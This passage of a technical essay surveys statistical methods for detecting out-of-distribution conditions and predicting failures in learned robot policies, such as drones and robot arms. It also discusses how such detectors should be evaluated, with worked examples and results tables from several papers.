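The weights also account for correlations between time steps. Each step's weight is the sum of the corresponding column of Σ⁻¹, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the rewards in an episode. For example, if the rewards at two steps have variances of 1 and 4 and a correlation of 0.5, the noisier step gets zero weight because it adds no information about an equal drop in both rewards.

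A test of the simple average reward can miss changes that the paper's tests detect. In the pendulum task, the simple test failed to detect an increase in the effort penalty even when the penalty tripled, while the paper's tests detected it every time. On the running robot, the simple test sometimes did better with 100 time steps than with ten full episodes of 1,000 steps each, because the later steps were noisier.

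The weights can also be misleading. With a longer pendulum pole, some rewards fell while the heavily weighted ones rose slightly, and the main test failed to detect the change. A variant that adds up only the worst time steps, after the same correction for noise and correlation, did better in some tasks but not in this case. Greenberg and Mannor's most robust option ran this variant alongside two standard tests, including the simple average.

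All of these methods require the outcome of each rollout. Getting it is easy when a simulator outputs rewards but takes much more work when a person has to check each delivery. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* extends Podkopaev and Ramdas's test to settings with few true labels. An automatic scorer labels many cases, and a person checks a small random sample to correct the scorer's bias. Suppose the scorer marks 10% of 200 deliveries as failures. On another 20 deliveries, it marks one as a failure and a person marks three. The scorer's failure rate on the checked deliveries is 10 percentage points too low, so the corrected estimate is 20%. The false alarm guarantee holds however inaccurate the scorer is, although a bad scorer makes the estimate noisier. The experiments covered image classification, language models and a telecommunications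 task, but not robots.

### A policy that was already poor

A drone that fails on half its flights everywhere is never OOD under the performance-based definition. The definition also becomes harder to apply as training performance gets worse. If the upper bound on the training failure rate is 95%, the robot would have to fail 600 times in a row for the Hoeffding test to output OOD.

Ranking the policies in *LIBERO-MAX* only by how much their success rates fell when the world changed would put SmolVLA first. But SmolVLA had succeeded on only 26.1% of the tasks without the change, and it lost 56.1% of those successes. MolmoAct2's success rate fell further, from 80.3% to 66.9%, and it was still far more useful.

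This is a fault if the alarm is supposed to mean danger, but I think it is better to keep "OOD" and "unsafe" apart because they call for different responses. A rise in cost suggests that the evidence from training no longer applies, so the engineers might collect data at the new site and retrain. A policy that fails 40% of the time in training doesn't need a detector, because the engineers already know about the failures and shouldn't deploy it for anything that matters. If "unsafe" means a failure rate above 5%, a policy at a new site can be OOD, unsafe, both or neither.

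| Failure rate in training | Failure rate at the new site | OOD? | Above the 5% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | No | Yes |
| 1% | 3% | Yes | No |
| 1% | 12% | Yes | Yes |
| 3% | 2% | No | No |

A single alarm for both would give the two robots' operators the same message. The second robot is safe enough by this standard, but its failure rate has tripled, and its operator would probably want to find out why.

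A definition can use separate terms and still include the limit. Podkopaev and Ramdas note that their test works equally well with a fixed threshold, such as a warning when accuracy falls below 80%, or a proportional one. *ROBOGATE* uses both types. It sets absolute limits on success, collisions and dropped objects, and caps cycle time and the rate of missed grasps at 1.1 and 1.2 times those of a baseline.

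Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, test only against a fixed limit. The monitor bets against the claim that the risk is below the limit. It starts with a wealth of 1 and, after each result, multiplies it by

1 + λ(z − ε)

where z is the cost, ε is the limit, and λ is the size of the bet, which can depend only on earlier results. Suppose ε is 0.1 and λ is 2. A failure multiplies the wealth by 2.8 and a success multiplies it by 0.8. If the true failure rate is exactly 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the wealth has no tendency to grow. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%. Three failures at the start take it to about 22 and set off the alarm.

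The limit in this test applies to the expected loss given everything that has happened so far, so the flights don't have to be independent. After one Amazon drone hit the crane in Arizona, the risk to the next drone on that route was presumably far above any reasonable limit, and an alarm would have been correct. A long run of successes can still delay the alarm, because each one shrinks the wealth unless the bets shrink too. Timans and colleagues tried the method on outlier detection and on models that output sets of possible answers, not on robots.

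### One kitchen, two verdicts

Under the performance-based definition, a kitchen is OOD only for a particular policy and cost function. A kitchen full of wicker bowls may be OOD for a robot that picks things up by suction and within distribution for one with fingers. For a single robot, whether a kitchen is OOD can depend on whether the cost function covers scratches on the worktop.

The verdict can depend on the safe distance used to calculate the cost. For the drone that now passes obstacles at 350 mm, the cost rose from 0 to 0.3 with a safe distance of 500 mm. With 300 mm, the cost is 0 at both sites, so the new site is within distribution. Farid and colleagues used 500 mm for their main simulations but 300 mm for the real drone. They also tried values from 100 mm to 1,000 mm and trained a separate policy for each, since a policy that learns from a different cost may fly differently. Their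 detector kept to its error limits throughout, which shows that the statistics work for any of these costs but not which cost is right.

Greenberg and Mannor's effort penalty is a more extreme case. It is a term in the reward, and the policy was fixed, so raising the penalty changed the robot's score but not how it moved or what happened to it. The test still reported deterioration. If the penalty stands for the price of electricity, the alarm might be useful to whoever pays for it, but it would be strange to say that the robot had left the conditions it was trained for.

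The dependence on the model is easier to defend, because people are poor judges of which changes will hurt a network. Podkopaev and Ramdas tested a digit classifier on images that they had blurred, scribbled over or shifted. Shifting the digit arguably looks the least harmful to a person, but it was the only change that consistently harmed the classifier, which had trained on clean images. They also added fog to photographs and tested a model that outputs a set of possible labels. Only the thickest fog consistently raised the share of sets that left out the right label by more than their tolerance of five percentage points. The fog did less harm when they built the model to output larger sets, so the same fog can be harmful or benign depending on how the model is set up.

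Supporters of the input-based definition could count it as an advantage that two robots with the same data would get the same result. But an engineer who applies it has to choose features and a cut-off, and these also depend on what the robot is for. The performance-based definition at least makes the choice explicit in the cost function, where someone outside the company can read it and object.

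The choice of cost function matters because a developer has an incentive to choose a lenient one. A cost function that counts only whether deliveries are completed will produce fewer OOD verdicts than one that also counts clipped cables. An insurer comparing two fleets would need to apply the same cost function to both and repeat the tests whenever either company updated its policy.

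## Whether lost performance can be detected before the robot fails

The cost-based test of Farid and colleagues can't warn a robot during a rollout, because the robot measures its cost only after the rollout ends. That delay is acceptable for an insurer comparing two fleets over hundreds of flights, but a drone heading for a tree needs a warning within seconds. In their experiment, a robot arm had to fail on three real bowls before the test output OOD, so the result could only protect later bowls. This is why they suggest a version that uses predicted costs.

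### What a timely warning requires

A failure predictor estimates whether the current rollout will fail. It needs a signal the robot can measure during the rollout, such as camera images, the policy's planned actions, or activity inside the policy's network. The signal also has to change early enough for a fallback to work. *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (Farid, Snyder and colleagues, 2022) describes a predictor for a drone that takes about half a second to stop. The predictor processes 20 images a second, so it has to predict a collision at least ten images ahead.

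Predicting failure also requires different data. A cost-based test needs only a score for each finished rollout, but a predictor has to link an early measurement to a later outcome. Engineers can learn this link from recorded failures, which are much easier to collect in a simulator than on a real robot. Alternatively, they can collect only successful rollouts and assume, as FAIL-Detect does, that a rollout heading for failure will look different.

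The guarantee has to cover the predictor's own errors. Successful rollouts are enough to limit false alarms, but limiting missed failures requires examples of failure. Most detectors limit only false alarms, including all four earlier failure detectors for robot policies that *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares.

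Predicting failures also differs from detecting that a robot is out of distribution under the performance-based definition, which concerns a whole site. If a policy fails on a quarter of its flights at its home site, a good predictor will raise many alarms there, even though the robot is within distribution.

### Learning from crashes

Farid and colleagues ran a fixed policy in simulated environments, recorded the images and outcome of each flight, and trained a network on these records to predict failure. The network takes the four most recent depth images and outputs "success" or "failure". A "failure" output at any point before a crash counts as predicting that crash, and one at any point on a flight that would have succeeded counts as a false alarm.

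Each flight therefore gives a single error of 0 or 1. Successive images within a flight depend on each other, but separate flights in this setup do not, so a PAC-Bayes bound applies. This time it limits the error of the predictor instead of the cost of the policy. With probability at least 1 − δ over the N training environments,

expected error ≤ average training error + √([D(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N / δ)] / (2N))

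where D measures how far the chosen distribution over predictors, P, has moved from the prior P₀. For 10,000 environments and a δ of 0.01, the margin is at least 0.022. The policy can be any black box, because the engineers choose a prior over predictors and not over policies.

They tested this on a drone among randomly placed obstacles, and on a harder course with extra obstacles hidden behind the visible ones. They also tested it on a robot arm that picks up one of three mugs, using policies from three stages of training.

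| Task | Policy's failure rate in simulation | Guaranteed limit on predictor's error | Error in simulation | Errors in real trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, random obstacles | 25.3% | 12.8% | 10.1% | 1 in 15 |
| Drone, hidden obstacles | 51.4% | 15.4% | 12.5% | 2 in 15 |
| Arm, best policy | 12.4% | 8.7% | 5.8% | 2 in 30 |
| Arm, middle policy | 22.3% | 13.0% | 10.1% | 4 in 30 |
| Arm, worst policy | 48.5% | 14.2% | 11.8% | 4 in 30 |

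A predictor that always output "success" would be wrong as often as the policy fails, so the policy's failure rate is the baseline error. The trained predictors cut that error by half or more. In the real drone trials, they missed no crashes and gave three false alarms. The predictor for the middle arm policy had an error rate of 13.3%, slightly above its limit, but one fewer error would have put it well below.

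Whenever the predictor stopped the real drone, the researchers flew the same course again without the predictor to see whether the drone would have crashed. An operator who acts on every alarm never learns whether a crash would have happened.

A useless predictor can also have a low error rate if failures are rare. Farid and colleagues give an example in which an observation and a hidden disturbance each take a random value between −1 and 1, and the robot fails if their sum is at least 1, which happens 12.5% of the time. Even when the observation is 1, the highest possible value, the chance of failure is only 50%. The predictor with the fewest errors therefore never raises an alarm. It misses every failure, yet its error rate is only 12.5%.

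Their remedy is to minimise a weighted sum of the two error rates:

(1 − λ) × missed-failure rate + λ × false-alarm rate

With λ at 0.5, the best predictor in the example raises an alarm whenever the observation is above 0.25. It misses about 6% of failures and gives false alarms on about 29% of successes. Its overall error rate is about 27%, more than twice that of the useless predictor, but most engineers would prefer it on a drone. Farid and colleagues prove limits on both rates, and the rates measured in simulation closely followed these limits as the weights changed.

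The limits depend on how many failures the training data contains. If useful limits required 100 failures, engineers would need about 100,000 flights to collect that many failures with a policy that succeeds 99.9% of the time. The limits also hold only for environments from the same distribution as the training environments, so they don't cover the OOD environments where an operator would most want a guarantee. Farid and colleagues leave those environments to future work.

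### Sentinel: plans that change and tasks that stall

Many recent policies plan a sequence of actions, called an action chunk, carry out the first few and then plan again. Consecutive plans overlap, so a monitor can compare the actions they contain for the same moments. If the earlier plan had the arm reaching left and the new one has it reaching right, something may be wrong.

STAC, the detector that Xu and colleagues found slow, works this way. It is half of Sentinel, a monitor that Agia and colleagues introduced in 2024 and that *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) presents again. STAC samples a batch of plans each time and measures the distance between one batch and the next over the steps they share. It uses batches because a policy can produce different plans from the same image, so comparing two single plans could give a false alarm. Engineers set its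 threshold using successful rollouts.

A robot can behave consistently while failing, as when an arm holds a box flap steadily in the wrong place until time runs out. The other half of Sentinel therefore uses a vision-language model to check whether the task is progressing. Neither half needs examples of failure or training for the particular task. Agia tested Sentinel on simulated tasks such as closing a box and covering an object, and on a real robot that tucked in a chair.

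The two halves, STAC and the vision-language model, detect different failures, but neither is well suited to early warning. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* objects that vision-language models are slow and raise an alarm only after an error is visible. It also argues that STAC tends to mistake an ordinary choice between actions for uncertainty. For example, an arm about to pick up one of two identical mugs may plan to take the left one, then the right one, and succeed either way.

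Podolinsky and colleagues tested their own version of STAC, with 10 sampled plans per step, on simulated tasks. They measured the share of failures caught in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. A perfect detector would score 100, and one that raised alarms at random at the start of rollouts would score about 20. STAC scored between 17.5 and 36.4 on tasks held out from the other detectors' training. These scores are weak, but they come from a rival group's implementation without the vision-language model, so they don't test Sentinel as a whole.

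### FIPER: novelty and indecision together

FIPER, the system in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, combines a novelty score based on random network distillation with a measure of uncertainty in the policy's planned actions. For the uncertainty measure, FIPER samples a batch of action chunks at each planning step and computes their entropy. The entropy is low if the samples fall into a few clear groups and high if they are scattered.

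Variance can be a misleading alternative to entropy. Suppose a drone's policy samples ten plans for getting past a tree, five of which go 5 metres to the left and five 5 metres to the right. The standard deviation is 5 metres, although every plan is sensible. If the ten plans are instead spread evenly from 4.5 metres left to 4.5 metres right, some go straight into the tree, yet the standard deviation falls to 2.9 metres. Entropy correctly rises, from ln 2 (about 0.7) for the two groups to ln 10 (about 2.3) if each scattered plan falls into its own bin.

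Estimating the entropy of a whole chunk would take a very large number of samples, so FIPER computes it separately for each future time step and adds up the results. It then sums both scores over short windows and compares each with a time-varying threshold set from successful rollouts.

FIPER predicts a failure only if both scores exceed their thresholds. Neither score is good evidence of failure alone, because a robot can succeed in an unfamiliar scene, and a policy that learned from varied demonstrations can be briefly undecided in a familiar one. Requiring both scores also preserves the limit on false alarms. If each exceeds its threshold on at most 5% of successful rollouts, both do so on at most 5%, and if the two were independent, the limit would be 0.25%.

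The rule makes missed failures more likely. When Farid and colleagues blew air across their drone's course, the depth images didn't show it, so a novelty score based on those images would have stayed low and prevented an alarm. A policy can also be confidently wrong. Acting on the wrong object accounted for 37% of the failures in Podolinsky and colleagues' largest dataset. When an arm reaches steadily for the wrong mug on an ordinary table, the scene may be familiar and the policy confident.

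The researchers tested FIPER in five simulated and real environments and report that it was more accurate than existing methods, warned earlier, and was better at separating failures from harmless unfamiliar situations. A performance-based definition requires this distinction, and FIPER makes it without recorded failures. But since FIPER calibrates only on successes, its calibration doesn't limit how many failures it misses.

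### SAFE and VLA-TuG: using the policy's own features

SAFE, which Gu and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses the internal features of a vision-language-action model to detect failure. A large policy's features may show whether a task is going well even if its actions don't. Podolinsky and colleagues reimplemented SAFE to compare it with their own method. SAFE trains a small network on features from successful and failed rollouts to produce a failure score at each step, then sets a time-varying threshold from successful rollouts, much as FAIL-Detect does.

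SAFE's training labels are a problem for early warning because they mark every step of a failed rollout as a failure. If an arm drops a cup after 10 seconds of a 30-second rollout, two thirds of that rollout's failure examples show a cup that has already fallen. The network can then score well in training by recognising dropped cups.

VLA-TuG, Podolinsky and colleagues' method, leaves out everything after the failure and labels every step before it as a failure. To time each failure, the researchers had Gemini, a Google model, watch a video of the rollout and mark the earliest moment when the mistake became apparent or, if there was no single mistake, when a human would have taken over. This cost about one cent per failed rollout.

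At each step, VLA-TuG averages the policy's features separately for the main camera, the wrist camera and the written instruction. It feeds the three averages into a small recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier steps. The network outputs a failure score and a predicted failure type, such as a bad grasp or the wrong object. This takes about 0.12 milliseconds on a graphics processor, compared with 54 milliseconds for the policy.

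The choice of labels made a large difference on LIBERO-X, a simulated benchmark of robot-arm tasks. On types of task held out from training, VLA-TuG scored 39.0 with its own labels and 21.6 with SAFE's, which is close to the score from guessing. On LIBERO-10, a smaller benchmark, the differences were mostly small, and SAFE's labels did slightly better on held-out tasks for one of the two policies.

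The method needs many failures. The LIBERO-X data contains 2,180 rollouts, of which 1,258 failed. For the real robot, Podolinsky and colleagues collected 399 rollouts of eight tasks, including 254 failures. On held-out real-robot tasks, VLA-TuG scored slightly better than the better version of SAFE, at 25.8 against 25.1. SAFE did better than VLA-TuG when the researchers moved the labelled failure times one second later.

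In a few demonstrations, an alarm paused the policy and the robot succeeded after a correction. In one, the gripper would otherwise have missed a mushroom. The researchers present these as illustrations and did not measure how often such corrections work.

### Limiting missed failures as well as false alarms

The engineer sets a maximum false-alarm rate and a minimum share of failures to catch in time, and VLA-TuG's guarantee covers both. A procedure called Learn-then-Test tries many thresholds on a calibration set of successes and failures. It accepts a threshold only if the results would be very unlikely had either target been violated. If it accepts none, it abstains, so the engineer learns before deployment that the predictor may not meet the targets.

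The test is strict because it corrects for trying so many thresholds. With 80 successful rollouts, it can certify a false-alarm rate of at most 20% only if the predictor raises six or fewer false alarms (7.5%). With 100 failures in the calibration set, it can certify that the predictor catches at least 35% of failures in time only if the predictor catches about half of those 100. The real-robot runs had only 12 to 14 successes for calibration, too few to certify useful targets.

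The two targets and the robot's failure rate together give a lower limit on the chance that an alarm is correct. For targets of 20% and 35%, this limit was about 71% on LIBERO-X, where more than half of all rollouts failed. For a robot that fails 5% of the time, the limit with the same targets is only about 8%.

### When the task is new to the predictor

A failure predictor is also a learned model, so it can encounter conditions its training didn't cover. This can happen even when the policy's training did cover them, because the two train on different data. For example, an arm may have learned to stack blocks from hundreds of demonstrations, while its predictor has never trained on a stacking rollout.

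Podolinsky and colleagues tested this by withholding tasks from the predictors' training. In the mildest test, the tasks were new but resembled training tasks. In the next, they were new combinations of familiar elements, such as a known skill with a different kind of object. In the hardest, a whole skill, such as pushing buttons, was missing from training. The table gives the early-detection scores of four methods. The scores for familiar tasks come from the same runs as those for new skills.

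| Detector | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New combinations | New skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-TuG | 67.8 | 40.2 | 47.0 | 39.0 |
| SAFE (recurrent version) | 62.5 | 40.4 | 41.2 | 30.1 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 71.2 | 30.6 | 22.3 | 15.9 |
| STAC | 24.6 | 28.0 | 28.7 | 21.5 |

Every detector that learned from the training rollouts, including several not in the table, was less accurate on new skills. Mahalanobis distance, which here measures whether a step is closer to failed rollouts than to successful ones, was the most accurate on familiar skills but worse than guessing on new ones. STAC's accuracy changed little because it doesn't learn from earlier rollouts, but it was already low on familiar skills. VLA-TuG kept more of its accuracy on new skills than the other learned methods, though it was still much closer to guessing than to perfect.

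Podolinsky and colleagues also report that their error bounds stayed valid on unseen tasks in up to 86% of runs, against at most 21% for baselines. This is the best evidence that a predictor's guarantee can hold under a shift, but the 86% is only six of seven runs and concerns only the false-alarm limit. The method abstained on the other seven of the 14 runs. It certified no runs at the strictest target, a 10% false-alarm rate, and abstained on between four and seven runs at the other targets.

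Depending on the targets chosen, the false-alarm limit held in 40% to 86% of certified runs, and the target for catching failures in time held in 57% to 90%. With both targets at 15%, the false-alarm limit held in six of the seven certified runs and the detection target in five, so both held in four or five. These targets are also easy to meet, since a monitor that sounded at random at the start of 15% of rollouts would meet both. With a more useful false-alarm limit of 30% and detection target of 45%, the false-alarm limit again held in six of seven runs, but the detection target held in only four.

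The 21% comes from one of the two baselines, which sets its threshold using the highest score in each successful rollout. The other baseline, SAFE's time-varying threshold, reached 29% with a 15% limit. Both did better with a 10% limit, reaching 50% and 36% respectively, but they can't be compared with VLA-TuG's procedure at that limit because it always abstained.

Much of VLA-TuG's advantage seems to come from a more cautious threshold. With a false-alarm limit of 25%, its procedure produced 22.7% false alarms on unseen tasks and caught 49.2% of failures in time. The first baseline, with a limit of 15%, produced 25.8% and caught 50.7%. The runs differ slightly, but the two thresholds perform almost identically. VLA-TuG's certified threshold kept false alarms within its stated limit, which is useful to an engineer, but it doesn't make the predictor any better at telling failures from successes.

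With the first baseline's limit at 20%, false alarms rose from 19.2% on familiar tasks to 37.2% on unseen ones, while the share of failures caught in time fell from 72.9% to 61.8%. Successful rollouts of unfamiliar tasks tended to get high failure scores, so the predictor was probably acting partly as a novelty detector, though it was not designed as one.

### Novelty as a check on the predictor

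A predictor's error limits hold only if new rollouts resemble the calibration rollouts, and a novelty detector can help check whether they do. Novelty has a smaller role here than in the input-based definition. A high novelty score would give the operator less reason to rely on the predictor, but the robot might still be doing its task well.

FIPER uses novelty differently. It raises an alarm only when the novelty score is high, so familiar inputs can block a warning. A novelty check on a predictor matters most when the predictor raises no alarm. Suppose the drone meets wildfire smoke and its predictor gives a low failure score. If the training flights included no smoke, that score is weak evidence of safety, and the novelty detector should flag it even without a failure alarm.

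The novelty detector is also a learned model, but it doesn't need a separate check for false alarms, because its guarantee covers only familiar runs, and those are what it trained on. It has no guarantee of catching unfamiliar runs. If it uses the same internal features as the predictor, both will miss a change that doesn't show up in those features. Sensors that the policy doesn't use, such as an airspeed sensor on Farid and colleagues' drone, would make a more independent check.

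Deciding what to do after the check is the more practical difficulty. If the operator ignored the predictor on every unfamiliar task, the robot would lose its warnings when they matter most, and VLA-TuG's score of 47.0 on new combinations shows that its warnings there still carry some information. I think the operator should keep using the predictor on unfamiliar tasks but trust it less. How much less is hard to say, because a novelty score doesn't measure how much worse the predictor has become.

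The performance-based definition can also be applied to the predictor. Its error on a rollout is 1 if it was wrong and 0 if it was right, and it is OOD at a site where its expected error is higher than in training. Farid and colleagues' test for policies would work here. If the training error is at most 12.8%, six errors in ten flights would be enough for the test to classify the predictor as OOD, but five would not. However, the operator has to wait for the predictor to make mistakes, and some of these may be crashes it failed to predict.

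The same difficulty affects Farid and colleagues' proposal to detect an OOD site from predicted costs. Suppose that in calibration a predictor catches 70% of failures and gives false alarms on 20% of successes. If it raises an alarm on 40% of flights in a new town, those rates imply that the drone would fail on 40% of its flights there. But if the false-alarm rate in the town has risen to 37%, as it did on Podolinsky and colleagues' unseen tasks, the same alarms imply a failure rate of only about 9%. If the drone fails on 10% of its flights in training, the town is OOD by the first estimate and within distribution by the second.

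An operator could tell the two readings apart by checking the true outcomes of a small random sample of flights. The sample would have to include flights on which the alarm sounded, and the drone would have to continue them anyway. If the first reading is correct, more than half of those flights will crash, so the operator would want to run them in a simulator or with a safety net.

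## How a detector should be tested

Researchers test a detector by comparing its alarms with a set of correct answers. If OOD means unlike the training data, the correct answer is the dataset an input came from, which researchers know when they build the test. If OOD is defined by how well the robot does its task, the correct answer is the outcome of the rollout, so they have to run the robot to find out. Using the task-based definition can reverse their conclusion about a detector, and it makes the test harder to run and interpret.

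### Shifted rollouts that succeed

Zhu and colleagues ran OpenVLA, a robot policy, on ten simulated tasks for a robot arm. They changed the starting conditions in seven ways: the background, the camera, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, visual noise, the layout of the objects and the robot's starting position. They ran 200 rollouts for each kind of change, or 1,400 in total. They picked the starting conditions without looking at the outcomes, so they could not favour easy or hard cases.

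If the test labels are based on the dataset, all 1,400 rollouts count as out-of-distribution (OOD), but if they are based on task outcome, only the 649 failures do. The failure rate ranged from 27.5% when the layout changed to 77.5% when the camera changed. A detector that perfectly matched the dataset-based labels would flag every rollout, so as a failure alarm it would be right 46% of the time.

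The real OOD detector, with an AUROC of 0.945, flagged 1,184 of the 1,400 rollouts and missed 216. All 216 misses are mistakes under the dataset's labels, but only 45 of those rollouts failed, so raising no alarm was correct for the other 171. As a failure alarm, the detector would have been right on 775 rollouts (55%), which is better than the perfect label. It flagged every camera change but only 61% of the layout changes, so many of its misses were on the least harmful kind of change. It would still make a poor failure alarm, because it flagged 77% of the successful rollouts.

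VLA-Scope runs its failure predictor only on rollouts that the OOD detector has flagged, so the 45 failures among the 216 unflagged rollouts would never get a risk score. The predictor's AUROC after 60 actions was 0.853 on the flagged rollouts and 0.850 on all 1,400, so leaving out the unflagged rollouts made the result look slightly better. If the predictor catches about 71% of the failures it receives, as it did on the full set, the whole system catches about 66%.

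Zhu and colleagues also tested the OOD detector, but not the failure predictor, on 500 unshifted starting inputs. The detector flagged 6% of them. If the robot had failed on 50 of those 500 and the detector had flagged failures no more often than successes, about three of the 50 would have received a risk score. A test that includes only shifted rollouts can't show how many failures on familiar inputs the detector misses.

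The failure predictor had an AUROC of 0.685 after 10 actions, 0.768 after 30 and 0.850 after 60. A version that used only the predicted kind of shift, not what the robot did, scored 0.674. After 10 actions, the full predictor was therefore hardly better than a rule that gives camera changes a higher risk than layout changes. Any AUROC that pools easy and hard conditions partly measures the difference between them, so this rule is a fairer baseline than chance (0.5).

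The evaluation held out one task at a time, which tests how well the system works on new tasks. The seven kinds of change were the same in training and testing, so the results are little evidence of how well it would work on an eighth kind. A nearest-neighbour detector that used only ordinary inputs had an AUROC of 0.818 instead of 0.945, and the lower figure is probably closer to what an engineer could expect for a change that nobody listed.

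### Novelty detectors scored by outcome

Lee and Har (2026) ran a larger test of the same kind in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*. They used LIBERO-PRO, a simulated benchmark that moves objects, changes their appearance or changes the surroundings. They ran 500 rollouts of a single policy in each of its 12 suites, which are groups of tasks with one kind of change. The success rate ranged from 11% to 97.8% across the suites.

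Their own detector, PFD (perturbation-based failure detection), makes four altered copies of the policy by adding random numbers to some of its weights. Each change to a weight matrix is

ΔW = (σ / √d) A Bᵀ

where d is the number of inputs to the matrix, A and B are thin matrices of random numbers, and σ sets the strength of the change. Thin matrices take much less memory than a full matrix of changes. The original policy and the four copies receive the same image, instruction and starting noise, and PFD measures how much their planned actions differ. If the training data pinned down what to do in a situation, small changes to the weights should make little difference. PFD averages the disagreement over five consecutive plans, and a rollout's score is the highest average it reaches.

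Lee and Har compared PFD with random network distillation and PCA-kmeans, two novelty scores that they fitted to successful rollouts under ordinary conditions. The table gives the AUROC for telling failed rollouts from successful ones in four of the suites.

| Change and type of task | Failure rate | PCA-kmeans | Random network distillation | PFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New object appearance, spatial tasks | 2.2% | 0.873 | 0.968 | 0.947 |
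| New surroundings, spatial tasks | 57.8% | 0.948 | 0.927 | 0.823 |
| Moved objects, object tasks | 79.0% | 0.369 | 0.604 | 0.640 |
| New object appearance, long tasks | 33.4% | 0.362 | 0.542 | 0.878 |
| Average of all 12 suites | 42% | 0.625 | 0.736 | 0.866 |

Every rollout here is OOD by the input-based definition, so the scores measure only how well novelty separates harmful changes from harmless ones. It does this very well in some suites and worse than guessing in others. A score of 0.362, for example, means that a failed rollout has only a 36% chance of looking stranger than a successful one. An engineer who tested PCA-kmeans on only one suite could conclude that it was excellent or useless, depending on the suite.

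PFD was the most consistent of the three, but the ranking changed on a real robot. The arm had learned to put a green cup in a box, and the researchers tested it with a black cup. On 30 successful and 20 failed rollouts, random network distillation scored 0.948 and PFD 0.862. Lee and Har suggest that novelty may track failure more closely when there is only one, fairly constrained task. The difference could also be due to chance. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval around 0.862 runs from about 0.75 to 0.97, though a paired comparison could be more precise because both detectors scored the same rollouts.

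PFD needs no training, but it does need a value for σ. The right value was 0.6 in simulation and 0.1 on the real robot, where 0.3 gave an AUROC of 0.40. The researchers chose the real-robot value using 20 successes and 10 failures with the green cup. The method therefore depends on some recorded failures, even though one of its attractions is not having to collect them.

### Counting alarms over a whole rollout

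A failure predictor updates its score many times in a rollout, so researchers have to decide which scores count. If any risk score above the threshold of 0.5 in the first 60 actions counts as an alarm, VLA-Scope caught 542 of 649 failures (84%) and gave false alarms on 381 of 751 successes (51%). If only the score at the 60th action counts, it caught 71% of failures and gave false alarms on 12.5% of successes.

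Both results come from the same scores, and which one to use depends on how the robot responds to an alarm. A robot that stops at the first alarm would abandon half of its successful rollouts. It might abandon more in practice, because the count covers only the first 60 actions and every successful rollout ran longer. Agia counts a warning at any step, and *SAFE* (2025) likewise computes its AUROC from the highest score in each rollout.

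Taking the highest score is also flawed, because longer rollouts have more chances to produce a high score. Successful rollouts end when the robot finishes, while failed ones in VLA-Scope run to the limit of 220 actions. Suppose a detector assigned a random number to every action. If every success took 100 actions and every failure took 220, a failure would have the higher maximum in 220 out of 320 cases, so this useless detector would have an AUROC of 0.69. A random detector run on the same rollouts is therefore a good baseline.

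Scoring only the rollouts still in progress creates a different distortion, because successful rollouts finish and drop out. All 1,400 of Zhu and colleagues' rollouts were still running after 60 actions, but only 226 successes were left after 120 and seven after 200. The F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught, rose from 76% after 60 actions to 98% after 219. By then every remaining rollout was a failure, so a monitor that always sounded an alarm would have scored 100%.

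The researchers therefore also scored all 1,400 rollouts at fixed fractions of their final length. The AUROC rose from 0.833 a quarter of the way through to 0.982 at the end. This keeps the sample constant, but nobody knows a rollout's final length while it is running. It also compares rollouts after different numbers of actions, since a quarter of a failed rollout is 55 actions and a quarter of a 100-action success is 25. The results up to 60 actions are the most useful to an operator, because they come from a constant sample and a time the robot can measure.

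### Accuracy and detection time together

A detector that is right only at the end of a rollout isn't much help, so researchers usually report detection time as well. The average detection time can mislead if it leaves out missed failures. Suppose four rollouts fail and the detector catches three of them, at 20%, 50% and 60% of the way through. The average over detected failures is 43%. If the detector also missed the failure it caught at 60%, the average would improve to 35%, although the detector would be worse.

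Lee and Har average detection times over detected failures only. They leave a suite out of a detector's average if the detector correctly identifies fewer than 40% of failures or fewer than 40% of successes. This removes misleadingly early times, such as the 3.6% that PCA-kmeans recorded in a suite where its balanced accuracy was 51%, about the same as guessing. But the averages for different detectors come from different suites, so they are not directly comparable.

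*SAFE* avoids the problem by giving a missed failure a detection time of 1, the end of the rollout. In the example, the average then rises from 0.575 to 0.675 when the detector misses another failure. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, use the same penalty and combine it with precision, the share of alarms that are correct. Their metric is the area under the penalised detection time curve, or AUCPDT. At each possible threshold they compute the precision and the average penalised detection time. They then discard any threshold that another one beats on both, and add up

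AUCPDT = Σ (Pₖ − Pₖ₋₁) × PDTₖ

where Pₖ is the precision at the k-th remaining threshold and PDTₖ is the detection time there. Lower is better. The sum starts from the failure rate, which is the precision of a monitor that raises an alarm at the start of every rollout.

Suppose 40% of rollouts fail, and the detector can reach a precision of 60% with a detection time of 0.3, 80% with 0.5, or 100% with 0.7. The area under the curve of detection time against precision, from 0.4 to 1, is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.30. A detector that never caught a failure would have an area of 0.6.

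Seligmann and colleagues used the metric to test their own detector, VLA-FAIL, which raises an alarm if the policy's internal features are far from those in its training data or if its successive plans disagree. They compared it with STAC on a large simulated benchmark, using the X-VLA policy. STAC separated failures from successes almost perfectly, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 1.00, compared with 0.94 for VLA-FAIL. But VLA-FAIL warned earlier and had a lower, and therefore better, AUCPDT (0.18 against 0.31). An operator who can stop the robot with little disruption would probably prefer VLA-FAIL, but one for whom false alarms cause serious problems might not.

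AUCPDT is a weak metric for comparing tasks because its worst possible score is 1 minus the failure rate, which changes with the task and the policy. On a block-handling task with X-VLA, STAC gave no useful signal and scored 0.46. VLA-FAIL scored 0.47 on a drawer task with another policy, although it was useful there, catching 69% of failures with false alarms on 33% of successes. AUCPDT is therefore suited to comparing detectors on the same set of rollouts, and an average of it over several tasks is hard to interpret.

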